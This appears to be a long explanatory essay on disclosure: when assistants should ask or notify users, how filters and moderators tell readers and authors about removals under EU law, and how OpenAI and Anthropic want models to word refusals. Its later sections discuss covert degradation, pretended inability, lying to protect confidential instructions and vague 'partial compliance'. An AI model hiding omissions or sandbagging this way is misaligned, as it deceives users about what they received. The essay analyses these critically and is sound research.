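The formula applies to one notice at a time, but people who see many trivial notices pay less attention to the rest. Suppose the software also announces every spelling change, and as a result a file notice raises the chance of detection by only 0.1 instead of 0.5. The value of the file notice falls from 108 seconds to 0.02 × 0.1 × 10,800 = 21.6 seconds, though it is still worth sending.

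If the user sees 100 spelling notices for each file notice, the direct net loss from the spelling notices is 100 × (0.5 − 0.06) = 44 seconds. They also make the file notice less useful, which loses another 86.4 seconds, about twice as much. A tool that weighs each notice's benefit only against its reading time will therefore send too many notices.

Developers may also have little reason to consider this loss of attention. A shopping app that sends needless messages also makes people less attentive to their bank's warnings, but the shopping company doesn't pay for the fraud those people then miss.

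### Assistants that estimate when to speak

Some recent AI assistants try to do such calculations themselves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model estimate how much a question would improve its next decision. For example, suppose the right shoe size is worth 10 points and the wrong size nothing. If two sizes are equally likely, buying now is worth 5 points on average and buying after asking is worth 10, so the question is worth 5. If one size is 95 per cent likely, the question is worth only half a point. The agent asks when the question's value is greater than the burden of asking.

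Dong and colleagues tested this method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points when the penalty for asking was high. The method removes the need for hand-tuned confidence thresholds, but someone still has to decide how much a question burdens the user.

A later comparison, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It adapted the method for customer-service tasks and tested it on eight models. It scored the burden on the user's attention from 0 to 100, with higher scores for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking.

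| Method | Task score | Attention cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on questions | 49.4 | 29.5 |
| Estimated value of each question | 47.4 | 30.7 |
| Limit of one to three questions | 44.7 | 13.7 |

Estimating the value of each question didn't save any of the user's attention, while a simple limit more than halved the attention used. Perhaps the models overestimated how much their questions would help. The limit also lowered the task score, so whether it is an improvement depends on how much a user values her attention. Zhang and colleagues point out that this varies between people and isn't known in advance.

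Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, trained a small model to decide when to offer unrequested help with coding, writing and everyday tasks. It speaks only if the chance that the user will accept is at least

C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN),

where C_FA is the cost of an unwanted offer, C_FN is the cost of missing a chance to help, and p_need is the probability that she needs help. This has the same form as Horvitz's h / (h + b), except that the benefit is multiplied by the chance that she needs it.

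After training, 22.9 per cent of the offers made by Fu and colleagues' model were unwanted, compared with 50.2 per cent for an earlier system. However, the earlier system used an older language model. Before training, Fu and colleagues' model already had a rate of 26.7 per cent, though it missed about a quarter of the chances to help. The trained version missed about one in a hundred, so the training seems to have reduced missed opportunities more than unwanted offers.

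All these methods make one decision at a time, but errors in a long task can build on one another, as they do when a document passes through a model repeatedly. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates where to place checks to minimise the expected total time, including the time to find and redo faulty work. In a test with 48 people, 81 per cent preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and the intermediate checks reduced task time by 13.5 per cent.

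An assistant could also learn thresholds from its user's past decisions, but those decisions are hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that a user who keeps clicking "allow" may not want the system to decide for her. She may be checking every request carefully, or not reading them at all. Software that counts clicks would ask her less often in both cases.

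### When the numbers mislead

A threshold is only useful if the probabilities compared with it are roughly calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance, for example, happen about 70 per cent of the time. When Fu and colleagues used uncalibrated probabilities, a fixed threshold of 50 per cent scored 80.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both unwanted offers and missed opportunities. A threshold calculated from costs alone scored 46.8, and one that also used the estimated need scored 70.3. A developer who can't check a model's probabilities may therefore do better with a simple rule, such as always asking before a permanent deletion.

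An average error rate can also mislead, as it did with Ms Thier's surname. Zhao and colleagues found that the newest Claude and GPT models never cancelled a reservation when the search reported a second match. But when the search returned only the first match and gave no sign of another, they acted in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. More careful reasoning can't help if the available information is the same whether there are one or two reservations. The researchers also added a customer with the same name and zip code to a retail test. When the lookup returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The average q across all customers could be tiny even if people with common names faced a much higher risk.

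When many people suffer the same error, one person's discovery can help everyone else. If 500 people are affected and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of catching the error, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. The formula therefore underestimates the value of a notice, provided the company investigates reports. After one report, the company could correct the error itself instead of waiting for the other 499 people to notice.

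The operator who sets the threshold may not bear the loss from errors. Suppose a company bears the full five-second burden of a file notice, through complaints and lost customers, but only 4 per cent of the loss when a file is wrong. The notice is then worth 4.3 seconds to the company, less than the burden, so the company stays silent, although the notice is worth 108 seconds to the user. The company has used the same arithmetic but left out most of L. An operator can also leave out losses to people other than the user, such as Mr Shur when his name is misspelt.

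### Hidden help

In the calculation so far, information has value only because it helps people avoid losses. But some philosophers argue that hidden influence can wrong a person even when she benefits from it. Suppose an assistant works out that its user would like to drink less. When she asks for somewhere to meet a friend, it lists the cafés first and the bars last without saying why. She goes to a café, enjoys herself and is glad the next day that she didn't drink, so the formula includes no loss.

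The argument is that people govern their own lives by acting for reasons they can recognise and endorse as their own. If the assistant had told her what it was doing, she could have considered its attempt to steer her and decided whether to go along with it. Because it hid the attempt, its plan shaped her decision in a way she couldn't take into account. The argument applies to deliberate, concealed influence on decisions, so it doesn't cover a keyboard that corrects "wprd" to "word".

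The best reply is that manipulation is wrong because the manipulator doesn't care whether the person has good reasons for what she does, not because the influence is hidden. Nobody notices everything that affects their choices, and some manipulation, such as a guilt trip, is open. On this view, an assistant designed to serve the user's own considered aims would do nothing wrong by reordering the list.

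This reply shows that she doesn't need a notice with every list, but it doesn't justify never telling her about the practice. She reasonably assumes that the assistant ranks places by how well they match her request. If she had asked it to help her drink less, or had agreed after it once explained that it would rank places this way, that assumption would be correct and a general notice would be enough. Without such a request or agreement, the assistant is only guessing what she would accept.

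A calculation could account for this with a penalty for hidden steering, but a large enough expected benefit would always outweigh it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) compares staying silent, asking, assisting and acting by their expected utility. It rules out actions in the outside world that the user hasn't authorised, however useful they might be, but still allows the agent to ask. Deliberate steering could be handled the same way, by requiring the assistant to get the user's agreement before it calculates anything.

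## Should people be told what a filter removed?

If Mr Shur's mail service mistakes the typist's email for spam, he doesn't see it, and she may conclude that he is ignoring her. He probably wants the filter because it spares him a lot of junk, but she didn't choose it. Telling one of them that the email was filtered doesn't inform the other, so a designer has to decide separately whether to tell the reader and whether to tell the author.

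### What existing filters disclose

| System | What the reader learns | What the author learns |
|---|---|---|
| Spam folder | The message is there, if he looks | Nothing |
| Rejection at delivery | Nothing | An error message |
| Silent deletion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Search notice | Some results are missing | Varies |
| HTTP 451 | A legal demand blocks the page | Nothing directly |
| Removal message | Sometimes a gap where the post was | The post is gone, and sometimes why |
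| Reduced reach without notice | Nothing | Nothing |

A spam folder needs almost no attention until the reader notices that a message is missing. If he is expecting a reply, he can search the folder for the sender's name. Searching works less well for messages he isn't expecting, and many services empty the folder after about a month. Silent deletion spares him even the small effort of checking, but then nobody can find the filter's mistakes.

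Telling every author as well might be fairer, but it is much safer when the system knows who the author is, as a social network usually does. A mail server can tell the author by refusing a message during delivery, so that the sending server reports an error. If it accepts the message first and replies later, the reply often goes to a stranger, because spammers forge their return addresses.

Search engines can disclose that they removed a result without showing it. When Google removes a result after a copyright complaint, it can put a note at the bottom of the page, often with a link to the complaint in Lumen, a public archive of such requests. The reader then knows the list is incomplete and can look elsewhere.

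Telling people that a filter removed something can also defeat the purpose of the removal. Since 2014, people in the EU have been able to ask search engines to remove some results about them from searches for their names. If a notice appeared only for people whose requests had succeeded, an employer who searched for an applicant's name could infer that the applicant had something to hide. Google instead adopted a general notice, shown on searches for most names, that some results may have been removed under data protection law. This is less informative, but a more precise notice would harm the person the removal protects.

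Websites have a standard way to disclose legal blocking. When a browser requests a page, the server returns a three-digit status code, such as 404 for a page it can't find. The code 451 means that the server is denying access because of a legal demand. The standard (Bray, 2016) recommends that the response also explain who made the demand, under which law, and which people and material it covers. With that explanation, readers know whose decision to challenge. If they saw a 404 instead, they would probably assume that the page had disappeared.

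The standard also lets a server identify the party carrying out the block, such as an internet provider, which may not be the party that demanded it. But Bray warns that some authorities may forbid any disclosure of their demands, so the absence of a 451 code is not evidence that a page is unblocked.

### Facebook users who didn't know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They asked each person whether a public story would appear in their feed if a friend posted it. Twenty-five of the 40 didn't know that Facebook left some stories out. When they missed a story, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

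People who had used Facebook for longer weren't more likely to know that it filtered their feed, and neither were those with more friends or a more heavily filtered feed. Those who knew had mostly compared what happened to different friends' posts, or had tried to adjust the feed. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group knew, and they mentioned the figures Facebook gave them on how many people each post had reached. Ordinary users didn't have these figures, which were what designers call a seam, a visible sign of how a system works.

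The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had posted, next to the part that had appeared in their feeds. Several had drawn conclusions about friends from the missing posts. One had assumed that a friend closed her account because of family trouble. Another, whose words gave the paper its title, had taken a friend's apparent silence as a sign that they weren't close. So besides missing some posts, these participants had blamed their friends for Facebook's choices, much as Mr Shur would blame the typist for a misspelling.

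Many participants were angry at first, but more than half came to appreciate the filter during the session, because much of what it hid didn't interest them. When invited to correct it, they moved only 17 per cent of the stories between "shown" and "hidden", but 43 per cent of their friends between "rarely", "sometimes" and "mostly shown". A list of friends whose posts rarely appear would therefore have been shorter and more useful than a notice for each hidden story, which would have been mostly a nuisance.

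Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered follow-up questions. Twenty-five said they had changed how they used Facebook, for example by sorting the feed by date or by clicking "like" more carefully. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. One participant had stopped using Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. The study had no comparison group and relied on people's own reports, and more people probably know about feed algorithms now. The study is still fairly good evidence that disclosure does not have to drive users away if they can act on what they learn.

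European law now gives readers part of that control. The very largest platforms must offer at least one way of recommending content that doesn't depend on profiling the user (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). In October 2025, an Amsterdam court found that offering the choice wasn't enough if the app didn't save it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court gave Meta two weeks to make a user's choice of feed permanent in the Netherlands, even after the user closed and reopened the app. Like a spam folder, an unprofiled feed gives readers somewhere to look when they suspect they have missed something.

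### Do explanations change what authors post next?

Reddit is a good place to study how explanations affect people whose posts are removed, because its moderators often explain removals in public comments. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Explanations were associated with lower odds of a user's later posts being removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

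This was a statistical comparison, not an experiment, so the explanations may have caused only part of the difference in removals. Moderators might make more effort to explain removals to people who seem willing to learn. Fewer removals could also mean that some people learned to avoid detection or stopped posting.

In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these outcomes. They collected almost 11.8 million explained removals on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, affecting about 9.3 million users. They called it self-censorship if a user posted much less afterwards, and resistance if moderators kept removing an unusually large share of the user's posts. They counted users who did neither as complying.

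Messages from bots were followed by the highest compliance and the least self-censorship. Messages from a shared "modteam" account, which don't show which moderator acted, were followed by the most self-censorship. Perhaps people find it easier to accept a rule applied by a machine than a rebuke from an anonymous group. But bots may also handle different users and offences, and the researchers identified bots only by words such as "bot" or "auto" in the username.

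Wording also seemed to matter. Longer explanations and direct personal address were associated with less resistance after routine violations, but could backfire after serious ones. The researchers tested 480 combinations of wording with source or offence, and 33 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Every removal in this dataset came with an explanation, so Zhou and colleagues can't show whether explaining works better than saying nothing. We also can't learn much from their results about explanations written by AI, because a Reddit bot usually posts text that moderators prepared in advance. A language model could write a separate explanation for every post, but it might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the removal. It would be safer for the software to record which rule the filter applied and which passage triggered it, and for the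 model only to put that record into readable prose.

Telling an author what a filter removed may change her behaviour, but it also lets her object when the filter was wrong and she has nothing to learn from the removal. A study that counts only later rule-breaking misses this second benefit.

### Reduced reach without notice

If a post is deleted, its author can usually find out by looking for it. Shadowbanning is harder to discover because she still sees the post where she left it. Universiteit Leiden (2025) describes it as making a user's posts and account invisible or harder to find while she can still see everyone else's. She goes on posting and may conclude that people have lost interest.

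Platforms have a reason to hide bans from spammers. A spammer who learns of a ban can open a new account within minutes, while one who doesn't may spend weeks posting messages that nobody sees. Techdirt objects to European notice rules on these grounds, complaining that the rules make websites explain themselves to trolls. The broader argument that visible rules help people evade them also applies to the hidden safeguards in AI models.

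Shadowbanning also hides the restriction from people the filter has misjudged. Suppose a filter restricts 1,000 accounts and 950 of them belong to spammers. Keeping the restrictions secret slows down the spammers, but it gives the other 50 users no chance to correct the error, and their lack of complaints makes the filter look more accurate than it is. A platform could reduce this problem without warning the spammers by having people review a random sample of restricted accounts, but that would help only the innocent users in the sample.

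### What Article 17 requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, settles most of this dispute in the author's favour. Article 17 applies to services that host users' material. If a service restricts something because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms, it must send the affected user a statement of reasons. Restrictions include removing content, blocking access to it, demoting it, cutting off payments and suspending an account. The statement must arrive by the time the restriction starts, and must include:

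- what the service did and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts it relied on, and whether it acted on somebody's report or on its own initiative
- whether software detected the material or made the decision
- the law or contract term involved, and why the material breaches it
- how the user can contest the decision, including by internal complaint, out-of-court settlement or going to court

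The statement must also be easy to understand and as specific as reasonably possible. It is therefore a case notice, and a general notice in the terms of service can't replace it.

The service needn't send a statement in two main cases: when it has no electronic contact details for the user, and when the material is "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. The spam exception avoids most of the problem with forged addresses and persistent spammers. But if a filter mistakes a small shop's announcements for spam, the service will presumably apply the exception and send no notice. The shop is still legally entitled to one, but has no easy way to find out that it should have received it.

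Article 17 also doesn't cover most of what surprised the Facebook users. If a feed shows a friend's post to few people because the software predicts that they will find it dull, the platform isn't claiming that the post broke a law or a rule, so it probably doesn't have to provide a statement. To the friend, this can look exactly like a demotion. Even when the platform must provide a statement, it goes to the post's author and not to readers.

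### Mekić v X

The first court ruling on shadowbanning under Article 17 came in a case brought by Danny Mekić, a doctoral candidate at Leiden, who had noticed that people couldn't find him on X. In October 2023, he had posted about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child abuse material. X's automated system flagged the post as possible child exploitation and restricted his whole account. According to the Court of Amsterdam (2024), the account no longer appeared among suggested names, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

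He learned of the restriction from other users, not from X. When he wrote to the company, he got an automatic reply saying that a specialist would review his request and "may get back to you in select cases." X's lawyers confirmed the restriction and its cause three months later, in January 2024. By then, X had reviewed the post, found that it broke no rule and lifted the restriction.

X argued that it hadn't restricted any specific post, only the account. The court replied that reducing the visibility of an account reduces the visibility of everything in it. X also pointed to the enormous number of posts it handles. The court found no exception for volume in the law and said that large platforms should make an additional effort.

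The court found that X had breached Article 17 but granted only a limited remedy. It refused to issue a formal declaration or order a new statement because Mekić had already learned the reasons through the dispute. It awarded him $1.87 for breach of contract, the price of about six days of his subscription. It also ordered X, under a different article, to give him a working point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day of delay.

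*The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) points out that even criticism of a scanning proposal had set off a scanner. It also explains why the case may be hard to repeat. Anyone can test whether an account appears in a search, but a post that the feed shows to fewer people leaves hardly any trace. Someone with 50 followers might never have found out, but Mekić, who brought the case, had over 20,000, some of whom noticed, and he knew enough law to represent himself.

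Larger awards are possible under other laws. Leerssen mentions a Belgian member of the European Parliament who won more than €27,000 from Meta under data protection rules because it had limited his visibility wrongfully and without telling him. Even so, a right to be told is hard to enforce if people have to discover the breach themselves. Regulators and auditors are better placed to find it because they can inspect a platform's records.

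### Enforcement so far

The European Commission's latest action deals mainly with what users can do after they receive a notice. In October 2025, it reached the preliminary view that people appealing a decision by Facebook or Instagram couldn't explain their case or supply evidence. On 30 November 2026, it made Meta's promises to fix this legally binding (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to comply. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users will get a text box and can attach up to three files. The Commission is still investigating how visible Meta makes political content.

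A text box is useful only if somebody reads what people write in it. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) reports continuing problems with wrongful account bans and suggests that Meta may be automating both the original decisions and the handling of complaints. The campaign group Repro Uncensored told her that it had documented more than 700 cases across Europe this year. The group wants deadlines for restoring accounts and wants to know who will review the new evidence.

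Users can contest a decision only if they know about it, and appeals sometimes succeed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) states that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes they resolved over one period, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. This rate can't be applied to all moderation, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist.

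### What notices cost

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database. At one count, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* listed 3.71 billion statements from 365 platforms over the previous 180 days, or more than 20 million a day. Platforms had made 42 per cent of the decisions without any human involvement.

These numbers are a poor guide to how often platforms restrict what people say, so they are a weaker argument against notices than they seem. A few marketplaces account for most of the volume, and Google Shopping alone files hundreds of millions of product delistings a month, according to *EU DSA*, a site that reorganises the data. Software can also send a standard message for almost nothing, though the recipient's attention is more limited. If a shop loses 5,000 listings under one rule, one message listing them all would probably be more useful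 than 5,000 separate emails.

Specific reasons take more work to give than standard ones, and platforms often don't provide them. The most common category in the database is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", from which an outsider can learn very little. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), a study based on design workshops with 33 people who work on moderation, one participant complained that TikTok only cites a "Community Guidelines violation". The user can press a button to appeal, but doesn't know what she supposedly did wrong or what happens next. Earlier research summarised by Zhou and colleagues found that pointing people to general guidelines made moderation seem less fair, and that clearer explanations improved trust.

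Volunteers do much of the moderation on Reddit. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) argues that more transparency could eventually reduce their work, because people who understand the rules break them less often. That depends on how long the explanations take to write. Suppose a moderator removes 200 posts a day, and explaining them all prevents 20 later removals that would have taken 30 seconds each. The explanations save ten minutes. Writing them by hand, at a minute each, would take more than three hours. Choosing a prepared reason for each post, at five seconds each, would take about 17 minutes, only about seven more than it saves, and would also help authors whose posts the moderator removed by mistake.

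These figures are invented and leave out the time spent on authors who argue back, but they suggest that volunteers should use prepared reasons for routine removals and write their own only for unusual ones. Reddit could make the prepared reasons more specific by having its software add the rule and the offending passage. It may soon have more reason to provide such tools, because in August 2026 the Commission added it to the list of very large platforms it supervises directly. Peers notes that fines under that regime can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

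## What should a model say when it will not fully help?

A filter removes existing text, but a language model can withhold material by never writing it. This leaves no gap on the page and no original to compare with the answer, so whether the user can tell that something is missing depends mostly on how the model words its reply.

### Six ways to hold back

Suppose a woman buys a second-hand filing cabinet, finds it locked, and asks a model how to open it without a key. Many models would explain how, but this one follows a rule against teaching people to pick locks. It could respond in at least six ways.

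| Response | How it might read |
|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't explain how to pick the lock, because the same steps would open other people's cabinets." |
| Refusal without a reason | "I can't help with opening locks." |
| Partial help, limits stated | "I won't explain how to pick it, but the lock usually has a number on it that you can use to order a new key." |
| Partial help, limits unstated | "The lock usually has a number on it that you can use to order a new key." |
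| Pretended inability | "I don't know how these locks work." |
| Deliberately weak answer | "Wiggle a paper clip in the keyhole until it turns. That's all there is to it." |

The responses run roughly from most to least open, which is not the same as most to least useful. When the model says it won't explain lock-picking, she knows to try a locksmith or a video if the number doesn't work. If it also says why, she may be able to correct a misunderstanding, such as the model thinking she was breaking into an office.

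When the model offers the number without mentioning any limits, its answer is true and may well get her cabinet open. But if the number has worn off, she may conclude that the model had nothing else to suggest. The paper clip answer is worse because she could spend an evening on it and blame her own clumsiness. It is an example of covert degradation, or deliberately giving a weaker answer while presenting it as normal.

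Every answer leaves things out, and a model doesn't need to mention that it skipped the history of lock-making. The omission in this case matters because the user asked for the missing part and the model withheld it under a rule she doesn't know about.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the latest revision, of 18 August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The quotations here come from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025).

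When a full answer would break a rule, the model should typically "briefly explain why it cannot provide a full answer" and then give as much safe help as it can. In one example, someone asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. OpenAI counts a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation, because the model could decline to help with the forgery and still explain how to appeal an insurer's decision. In some other cases, such as when a user states an illegal purpose, the model should simply refuse.

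In another example, a developer (a company that builds a product on OpenAI's model) has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI classes an answer that gives only the kilometres as misleading, even though the user can see which unit it used.

"I can't answer in miles" is literally false, since the model could do the conversion. Most people will understand "can't" as "I'm not allowed to", so it does little harm here. In the filing cabinet case, "can't" could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is withholding it. "I won't" is clearer. OpenAI lists "Sorry, I won't engage with content like that" as a refusal that might sound judgmental, but the judgment seems to come more from "content like that" than from "won't".

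Some of OpenAI's own example answers are less open than its rule calls for. When a user asks for content that makes a competitor look bad, the recommended reply offers to highlight the strengths of the user's product without saying that the model is declining to write an attack. In another example, a recipe app's assistant responds to a question about sports news by stating that its expertise is in cooking. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, noticed that in an off-topic example from an earlier version, the model also avoided saying that it wouldn't help. Anyone who asks a recipe app about sport will understand that it is declining, but the user who asked about a competitor may not realise that the model has replaced the task.

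### Confidential instructions

The metric rule has an exception. If a developer explicitly marks an instruction as confidential, the model may apply it without telling the user, even if this misleads her. So a developer who marks the units rule confidential could get answers in kilometres without the explanation.

OpenAI ranks the possible responses to someone probing for a secret from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission, and revealing the confidential information. Refusing is more honest than lying, but it can give the secret away. If a confidential instruction bans a certain word and the model refuses to answer only when asked about that word, a user can find it by trying one word after another until the model refuses. OpenAI therefore allows the model to lie as a last resort, but not to protect an instruction it only assumes is private.

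OpenAI applies similar reasoning to dangerous knowledge. If someone describes mixing certain chemicals and asks whether the model knows of a use for the result, the model may say it doesn't, because refusing would confirm that the person had guessed a weapon recipe. The model is pretending not to know, which can reasonably be defended because the truth could endanger other people.

A third example is harder to defend because the model lies only to keep a company's supplier secret. The company has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and doesn't want users to know. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI warns developers that using its models to mislead people may break its usage policies, but it still expects the model to go along.

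OpenAI requires more disclosure for omissions that a government demands than for those due to its own safety limits. If local law forces a model to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow, each response must state what type of information is missing and why. This is a case notice, much like the 451 code for blocked web pages. The duty to explain OpenAI's own safety limits applies only "typically" and has the lowest level of authority in the Spec, so the context of a conversation can override it. A user who needs the missing information has much the same interest in knowing that it was left out in both cases.

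### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its models to behave, states that Claude "does not need to share its reasons for declining" if it thinks that prudent. But Claude should be "transparent about the fact that it isn't helping" and act as a "transparent conscientious objector". The blogger thezvi quotes these passages, the main ones on declining, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*.

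If Claude helps, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic rules out "deceptively sandbagging", intentionally giving a lower-quality response while "implying that this is the best it can do". thezvi thinks being open about holding back is a good rule for people too.

The two companies' rules compare roughly as follows.

| Response | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
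|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refusal without a reason | Mainly for stated illegal purposes | Allowed if Claude thinks it prudent |
| Partial help, limits stated | Usual choice | Allowed |
| Partial help, limits unstated | Misleading, unless the instruction is confidential | Not allowed |
| Pretended inability | Only to protect certain secrets or on explicit instruction | Conflicts with declining openly |
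| Deliberately weak answer | Misleading by default | Ruled out explicitly |

The clearest difference is that OpenAI usually wants the model to give a brief reason, while Anthropic lets Claude withhold it. A reason helps the user correct a mistake, but it can also point a dangerous user towards the detail that matters, and a model may give a plausible reason that had no part in its refusal. It seems more important for the model to say that it is holding something back, because that is enough for the woman with the cabinet to know she should try a locksmith.

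Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and some of Anthropic's specialised models don't fully fit the constitution. Even a model that follows the rules perfectly can't disclose when other software affects its answer without its knowledge, such as by passing the request to a weaker model.

### How safe-completion training works

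In August 2025, OpenAI published a way of training models to give partial help. Earlier models mostly learned to either answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how badly this can go with a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks. o3, an older OpenAI model, answered in full when the question was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused completely when asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

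The newer method judges the answer instead of the apparent intention behind the request. It has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that gives only general guidance, and a refusal that offers a brief reason and an alternative. In the second, the model writes answers and two automated graders score them from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s). The reward is

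r = h × s.

An unsafe answer with an s of 0 scores nothing, however helpful it is, and a useless answer scores little even if it is perfectly safe. An answer can score well on helpfulness directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives or a "transparent, well-reasoned" refusal. Here are some invented scores for the filing cabinet.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
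| Full lock-picking instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Order a key, limits unstated | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Order a key, limits stated | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The method clearly favours partial help over a flat refusal, but it favours stating the limits only if the helpfulness grader gives credit for that. The grader might raise the last answer's score to 0.75 for being open about its limits, or lower it to 0.65 because the answer starts by declining.

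### What the training achieved

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had the new training, and also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training.

GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with an unclear purpose and 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5 is also better than o3 in other ways, so comparing the two smaller models is a fairer test of safe-completion training. In that comparison, the training improved safety on prompts with an unclear purpose and left it about the same on the others. The failures of the model trained this way also tended to be less serious.

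The smaller model's safe answers became more helpful, especially on malicious prompts, where their score rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which by definition gives a hard refusal the lowest score. A model that replaces "I can't help with that" with general safety advice moves from 1 to 2, whether or not the person wanted the advice.

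Human reviewers also preferred the new approach. In a comparison on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they found GPT-5's answer more helpful 56 per cent of the time and o3's 32 per cent of the time; the rest were ties. They rated 90 per cent of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85 per cent of o3's. But the reviewers saw two answers side by side, so they could notice when one contained something the other lacked, whereas an ordinary user sees only one answer.

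### Whether safe completions hide what is missing

Safe completions make answers better, but they could also make omissions harder to see. The model often applies the same rule that would have led to a flat refusal, but does so within a useful answer, where users are much more likely to miss what was left out.

GPT-5 answered the fireworks question by first listing the kinds of detail it wouldn't provide, then suggesting certified equipment and the manufacturer's data sheet. A professional reading that answer would know what to look for elsewhere.

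The middle kind of response, the safe-completion, is more worrying. Yuan and colleagues include a brief reason in their definition of a refusal, but define a safe-completion only as general guidance that stays within the rules. For example, the model may answer a question about car thieves' methods with a broad overview. A driver who wants to protect her car could mistake that overview for everything the model knows.

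Their scale for helpfulness has the same gap. An answer scores 3 if it meets part of the request and 4 if it meets all of it, and neither score depends on whether the answer mentions what is missing. A grader who mistook an incomplete answer for a complete one could give it a 4. The main results include no separate measure of disclosure.

OpenAI nevertheless predicted that its change to safe completions in September 2025 would make responses "more helpful and transparent" around safety boundaries. The evidence for greater helpfulness is much stronger than the evidence for greater transparency. In March 2026 the company announced that another update, GPT-5.3 Instant, would cut unnecessary caveats that interrupt a conversation. That is a reasonable aim, but a model trained to write fewer caveats might also drop sentences about what it left out, because they look a lot like caveats.

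Some later work tries to keep the refusal visible. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method for giving explanations and constructive alternatives instead of bare refusals. Its stated aim is to preserve the refusal boundary rather than replace the refusal with safe content.

### The response people liked best

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues as evidence that users find a refusal particularly frustrating when it gives no reason. The 2024 study didn't vary the user's purpose, so it left open whether people would accept a refusal more readily if they knew their purpose was bad.

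Zheng and colleagues tested this with 480 people recruited online. Each participant used four simulated chatbots, covering offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy. With each chatbot, the participant saw one request with a harmless purpose and one with a harmful purpose. For instance, someone might ask for classic jokes to put in a coffee-table book or to adapt into insults.

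One of the two requests got a full answer and the other got some form of refusal. GPT-4o had written all the responses in advance. Participants rated each response immediately on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration. This produced 3,840 ratings of responses, including about 480 for each form of refusal, since each person saw each form once.

People's assigned purpose made almost no difference to their reactions, and they preferred full answers even when that purpose was harmful. Their reactions depended mostly on whether the response matched what they expected. Among the refusals, "partial compliance" did best, reducing negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

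Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a response that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", without any statement that the model is refusing anything. They write that it creates "an illusion of compliance". This is more troubling than their shorter summary, general information without actionable details, which sounds like ordinary partial help. In the filing cabinet table, partial compliance falls somewhere between partial help with unstated limits and a deliberately weak answer.

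So the refusal people liked best was also the one that told them least about being refused. This isn't very surprising, since someone who doesn't notice a refusal has little reason to be annoyed by it. The participants were also acting out a purpose the researchers had given them, so nobody went on to use the vague answer and find out what it lacked. The transparency rating doesn't solve this problem, because people can't judge how open a response is about an omission they haven't noticed.

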